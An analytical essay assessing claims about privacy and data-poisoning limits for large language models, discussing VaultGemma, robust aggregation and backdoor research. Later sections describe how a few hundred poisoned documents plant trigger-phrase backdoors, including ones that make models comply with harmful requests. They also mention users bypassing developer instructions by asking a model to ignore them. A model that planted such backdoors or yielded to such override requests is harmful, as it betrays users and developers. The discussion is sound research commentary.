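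VaultGemma's training also used far more computation than is usual for a model of its size. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation for non-private training is about 20 per parameter. The same computation could have trained a non-private model with roughly 50 billion parameters.

VaultGemma's training protected sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, which is about 13 for each parameter. VaultGemma lost a lot of accuracy even though it had more protected sequences than parameters. One reason is that the training had to protect each sequence over 100,000 steps, while Theorem 1 concerns a single average.

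Privacy for sequences is also much weaker than privacy for users. Someone who has written a million words could account for over a thousand sequences. Even a single short document could appear up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. By the simple rule for repeated records, seven copies at ε = 2 give a factor of e^14, the same as in the iOS example. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, say user-level privacy would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users.

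VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it, and apparently no larger one has been published since. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their example in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026). They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and had another model check each claim against the original article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but was trained on the same data mixture, reached 50.3%. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the articles were written after it was trained.

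Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the share of supported claims about AI topics was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Ramesh and colleagues found that privacy spreads a model's probabilities over more possible words, so the model tends to produce a false claim where it might have produced none.

They also trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even those that it saw 60 times per pass. A larger dataset would need less noise for the same ε, so these numbers do not apply to a model like VaultGemma, but they may explain why private training reduces accuracy most on trivia.

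In return, VaultGemma seems not to reproduce its training text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave each model the beginnings of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them exactly or almost exactly. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages, but the test detected none from VaultGemma. The test would miss a secret that a model revealed in different words, but the formal guarantee also covers that case if the secret appears in only one sequence.

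In the same comparison, newer non-private versions of Gemma reproduced less text than older ones, which the researchers attribute to changes in design and training. Theorem 1 limits the accuracy of models with a privacy guarantee, but not how much a developer can reduce leaks without one.

### Secrets in other people's data

Even perfect user-level privacy would not cover what relatives, colleagues or strangers have written about a person. Correlated differential privacy is meant to protect that information too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention rumours about celebrities, company secrets leaked by an employee, and contagious or hereditary diseases. Police identified the "Golden State" murderer by DNA although they had no record of his own DNA. In the 2023 version, the authors add that users of Pegasus spyware have infected the phones of a target's relatives.

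Deleting the sensitive passages is unlikely to solve the problem, because a conversation can hint at someone without naming them, and several harmless remarks by different people can together reveal a secret.

Sinha and McKenna describe the same limit in VaultGemma. The model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally repeat one that appears in many. A private model learns that Paris is the capital of France this way, and it would learn a widely shared rumour the same way, because the definition of privacy does not distinguish between them.

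Still, the word "flawed" in the 2022 version is too harsh. No method could hide everything that other people's data imply about a person without also discarding general knowledge, such as the fact that a disease runs in families. But El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors are right that the standard guarantee covers less than most people mean by privacy, and covering more would reduce accuracy further. If ten people have written about a secret, a developer who wants to protect it with a combined ε of 2 would need ε = 0.2 for each of them. By Steinke and Ullman's formula, reaching the same accuracy would then take about ten times as many users.

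## Why poisoned data are said to be unavoidable

A program that averages users' vectors cannot always tell a poisoner from an honest user with unusual habits. According to Theorem 2 in the paper, this difficulty makes some minimum error unavoidable.

### One list of vectors, two honest groups

Suppose ten users each send a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is a poisoner. Nine send −1 and one sends 1. If the poisoner sent the 1, the honest users' average is −1. If the poisoner is one of the nine, the honest users sent eight −1s and one 1, and their average is −7/9. The program receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it is in. The two averages are 2/9 apart, so even the safest answer, halfway between them, is wrong by 1/9.

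The proof does the same with N users, f of them poisoners, and vectors of length Δ. In this case, N − f vectors point in one direction and f in the opposite direction. The two possible honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any estimate differs from at least one of them by at least fΔ/(N − f).

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors state a lower bound of f²Δ²/(2(N − f)²) on the squared error, and add in a footnote that their proof supports a bound almost twice as large. Their example has one poisoner per thousand users and a trillion parameters, with Δ = √d = 10^6. The squared error is then at least 5 × 10^5 under the stated bound, or about 10^6 with the sharper constant. They give the second figure, which corresponds to a distance of about 1,000, or 0.1% of the radius Δ.

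For a model of this size with a billion users, privacy requires noise of about the same length. Ten billion users would reduce that noise to a length of 100 but would not reduce the poisoning error, which depends only on the poisoners' share. If half of all users are poisoners, the minimum error is Δ, which a program could match by ignoring the data and always answering zero.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula and matters only because El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors expect Δ to grow with it. A program can get close to the minimum error by shortening every vector longer than Δ and then taking the ordinary average. Its error is never more than 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the minimum. In the example, the poisoners can therefore move the average by at most 0.2% of Δ. As with privacy noise, this shift matters mainly near the end of training.

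### Users spread in many directions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' reason for expecting Δ to be about √d does not fit the proof well. The 2022 version derives this estimate from a normal distribution in which users differ equally in every direction, so a typical vector has length σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation in each direction. But the proof puts the honest users in two opposed clusters. In the example, the honest group that includes both clusters has a standard deviation of about 63,000 along the line between them, compared with 1 along any line for the normal distribution with σ = 1.

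*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods for averaging vectors when someone has corrupted a share ε of them. If the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the best possible error is of order σ√ε, however many dimensions there are. With σ = 1 and one poisoner per thousand, that is about 0.03 instead of 1,000. The two results are consistent, because σ = 63,000 gives an error of about 2,000, the same order as in Theorem 2. Poisoners can move an average far only by pushing in the same direction, and if honest users vary little in that direction, the extra variation makes the poisoners detectable.

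With a billion users, such methods would estimate the honest users' average with an error of only about 1, a thousandth of the paper's figure. The authors could object that the methods need more users than exist, since Diakonikolas and Kane give a requirement of about d/ε² vectors for a normal distribution, which here means 10^18 users. With only a billion, the vectors vary more in some directions by chance, and the largest standard deviation is about 1 + √(d/N), or 33. The error of about 1 already includes this effect.

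A stronger objection is that variation is uneven. Gradients seem to lie mostly in a few directions, which helps with privacy but makes poisoning harder to resist. If vectors of length 10^6 vary equally in 10,000 directions instead of a trillion, the standard deviation in each direction is 10,000 and the error is about 300, not far from the paper's 1,000. The outcome therefore depends on how much real users differ in the direction where they differ most, which El-Mhamdi and his coauthors do not estimate.

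The computation required is another obstacle. Simple defences include taking the median of each entry separately and taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Diakonikolas and Kane note that both can be wrong by about ε√d even when honest users vary equally in every direction. In the example this error is 1,000, so the paper's figure fairly describes defences that need little computation, but not all possible defences.

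The methods whose error does not grow with d used to need at least nd² operations for n vectors, which is far too many for large models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to roughly nd with a method called RandEigen. RandEigen compresses the vectors by random projection and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then removes vectors at random, with those farther out in that direction more likely to be removed, and repeats this until the variation stops falling.

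In one test, 20% of participants were malicious and used an attack designed to defeat such filters. BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, kept an accuracy of 92.7% when protected by the RandEigen filter, compared with 44% and 47% under two earlier filters. In tests with poisoned images instead of false gradients, RandEigen cut the success rate of two attacks from over 85% to below 5%.

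These are good results, but for models far smaller than the ones the paper is about. The proven guarantee is much weaker. For poisoned shares of up to one twelfth, it allows an error of about 116 times the largest standard deviation, however few poisoners there are. In the trillion-parameter example with a billion users, that is an error of about 3,800, more than the 2,000 guaranteed by simply limiting the vectors' length. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed without moving any single average far.

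### Attacks on a single answer

The 2022 version contains another argument about poisoning, which the 2023 version omits. In it, an attacker wants the model to get one particular question wrong, knows that question, and can replace a share η of the training examples. The argument cites a manuscript that was then anonymous and that Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues later published under their names as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). If some available model fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest error rate that a learning method can guarantee is of order η times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible combination.

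Suppose 1,000 unrelated facts each make up 0.01% of the training data and 0.01% of the questions people ask. An attacker who can replace 0.01% of the training examples can remove every mention of any one fact, and the model then has to guess when asked about it. Together, the facts account for 10% of all questions, so the attacker can threaten any question in that 10%.

Poisoning does more harm when no model can predict the data perfectly, as is the case with human language. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable additional error is then of order √(VC dimension × η), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, the additional error rises from 10% to about 32%. Only methods that make random choices can achieve this, because an attacker can make a method without randomness fail almost always.

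Chornomaz and colleagues use a learning method that resembles a standard tool of differential privacy, which helps in judging the paper's demands for privacy and robustness together. Any one user's data has little effect on a private program's output, so a few poisoners also have little effect. But this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoners grows. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoners can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.7, while for a hundred the limit is about 22,000. Privacy and robustness therefore support each other against a few attackers and hardly at all against a large campaign.

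El-Mhamdi and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a handful of poisoned examples, "perhaps even a single" one, could defeat a model with far more parameters than data. But language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens, and the VC dimension is not the number of parameters, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues also uses a specially designed set of data. Still, the underlying idea suits language models better than Theorem 2 does, because an attacker can concentrate on subjects about which honest people have written little.

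### Whether smaller models are safer

Neither argument shows that shrinking a model would protect it, and Hoang later conceded much of this in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024). In earlier theory, an attacker could keep the gradient's length at least of order √D at the end of training, where D is the number of parameters. Hoang writes that it was unclear whether the resulting model was any worse than a smaller one.

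He then proves a more direct result for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. Let H be the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. If

D ≥ 169 H²/P²,

attackers can choose any model they like and make it a resting point, where the program's estimate of the average gradient is zero and training stops. This holds even if the program protects itself with the geometric median or by limiting the length of each gradient. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is 1.7 million parameters.

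The proof relies on the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Most of an honest gradient therefore points in directions other than the one in which the model should move. If every gradient has length 1, each honest one contributes on average at most 12/√D in the useful direction, where D is the number of parameters, while a poisoner can put the full length into a single direction. With 1.7 million parameters, √D is about 1,300, so a hundred honest examples together contribute on average at most 0.92, which is less than the 1 that a single poisoned example can contribute.

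Hoang assumes that the honest examples vary equally in every direction, the case where the stronger methods in Diakonikolas and Kane's survey do well. He leaves open whether his result extends to other defences. The theorem also requires about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters, although a variant covers smaller amounts if there are enough poisoned examples. Although training cannot leave a resting point, it will not necessarily reach one.

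Hoang's experiments support the claim about size more directly. He trained simple classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes). The attacker sent false gradients, and the program discarded the most extreme values of each gradient entry before averaging. As the number of parameters grew, the classifiers first improved and then became very poor, although at most 1% of the data was poisoned. In a test on artificial data, two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear regression.

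A smaller model can therefore be more accurate than a larger one under attack. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and their coauthors had described this trade-off, but Hoang demonstrates it only for models far simpler than a language model. He says the question remains open for neural networks, and expects any similar threshold for them to be higher.

### The 250-document experiment

The largest experiment on poisoned language models does not follow either theorem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training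 set. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make the model write gibberish only when a prompt contained a certain phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

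If Theorem 2 explained this vulnerability, the attack should have become about 20 times weaker between the smallest and the largest model. Under Hoang's formula, a poisoned share of 0.00016% would become dangerous only at about 66 trillion parameters. Both results concern attackers who want to shift the model as a whole, whereas a backdoor changes its behavior in one situation. Honest users almost never write the secret phrase, so the model learns nearly everything about it from the attacker. The argument about rare subjects, which El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors dropped in 2023, fits this much better than Theorem 2, which they kept.

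Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned finished models to refuse harmful requests. A roughly constant number of poisoned examples taught the models to comply when the trigger phrase was present, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This supports El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors' worry about scale, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant text without requiring them to plant more of it. But it does not show that robustness reduces accuracy. The experiment tested training without a special defence, and a developer who found and deleted the 250 documents would lose no accuracy.

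Real attackers could probably supply far more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

Evidence about political propaganda is less direct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, and call a rate of one poisoner per thousand users "extremely optimistic". The removals show that attempts to create fake accounts are common, but not how much text from such accounts reaches a training set. They also suggest that anti-Muslim propaganda partly explains the anti-Muslim bias of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They cite evidence that such propaganda campaigns exist,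 but none that the campaigns' texts were in GPT-3's training data.

### Harmful text from honest users

Even if a model were perfectly protected against poisoners, it would still be trained on what everyone else writes. Many real people produce hate speech, bullying and misinformation, and some influence campaigns encourage them, for instance by liking and sharing posts that suit the campaign. Filtering out fake accounts would not remove those posts. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors also worry about what they call "mute news", important subjects that get little attention, such as human rights abuses or the early spread of COVID-19. A model that reproduces the most common views will underrepresent these subjects too.

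El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors conclude that fitting past data is a political choice, and that people should decide together which texts deserve repeating. They are right that the honest average is not always a good target. This makes Theorem 2 less important, because it covers only how far a program ends up from that average. The problem is also less serious for a chatbot than for a recommendation system, because a language model can use the hateful posts it has read to recognize hatred, and its developers can later train it not to write such posts.

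### Fixes without guarantees

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and their coauthors do not trust this later training or the other common remedies, which they call "alchemical fixes". They object to testing because nobody can try every possible prompt, and they cite a figure that 15% of Google's daily searches are new. They also mention that YouTube gave mostly scientific results for "climate change" and mostly unscientific ones for "climate manipulation", so an auditor who tried only "climate change" would have been misled. Correcting a problem in one case may also leave it in others. A translation system that assigned genders to neutral Turkish pronouns was corrected in 2018, but the same problem appeared with Hungarian in 2021.

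El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors argue that fine-tuning on better data helps but does not reveal how a model will behave in unusual conversations. GPT-3 gave a factual answer when asked directly about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but after a series of questions typical of conspiracy forums, it described QAnon as a government insider exposing the "Deep State". In 2023 they added a discussion of pre-prompting, in which a developer puts written instructions before the user's text, and objected that users can get around it with simple requests to ignore the instructions. They describe alignment as training a system to follow human preferences, and say that no reliable method exists and that developers lack a large, secure record of those preferences.

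These arguments show that the remedies are unproven, but not that they fail. The objection to testing is strong for backdoors, however, because the models in the 250-document experiment behaved normally until the phrase appeared, and a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it by chance.

It is less clear whether later training removes poison. When Souly and colleagues gave a model the language-switching backdoor and then trained it further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training. They did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the full process that turns a language model into a chatbot, and they call previous findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived two common training methods used in that process, in models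 with up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they had inserted theirs after the initial training.

Later training can also introduce poisoned data. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate, and these datasets are small enough that one person might contribute a large share of them.
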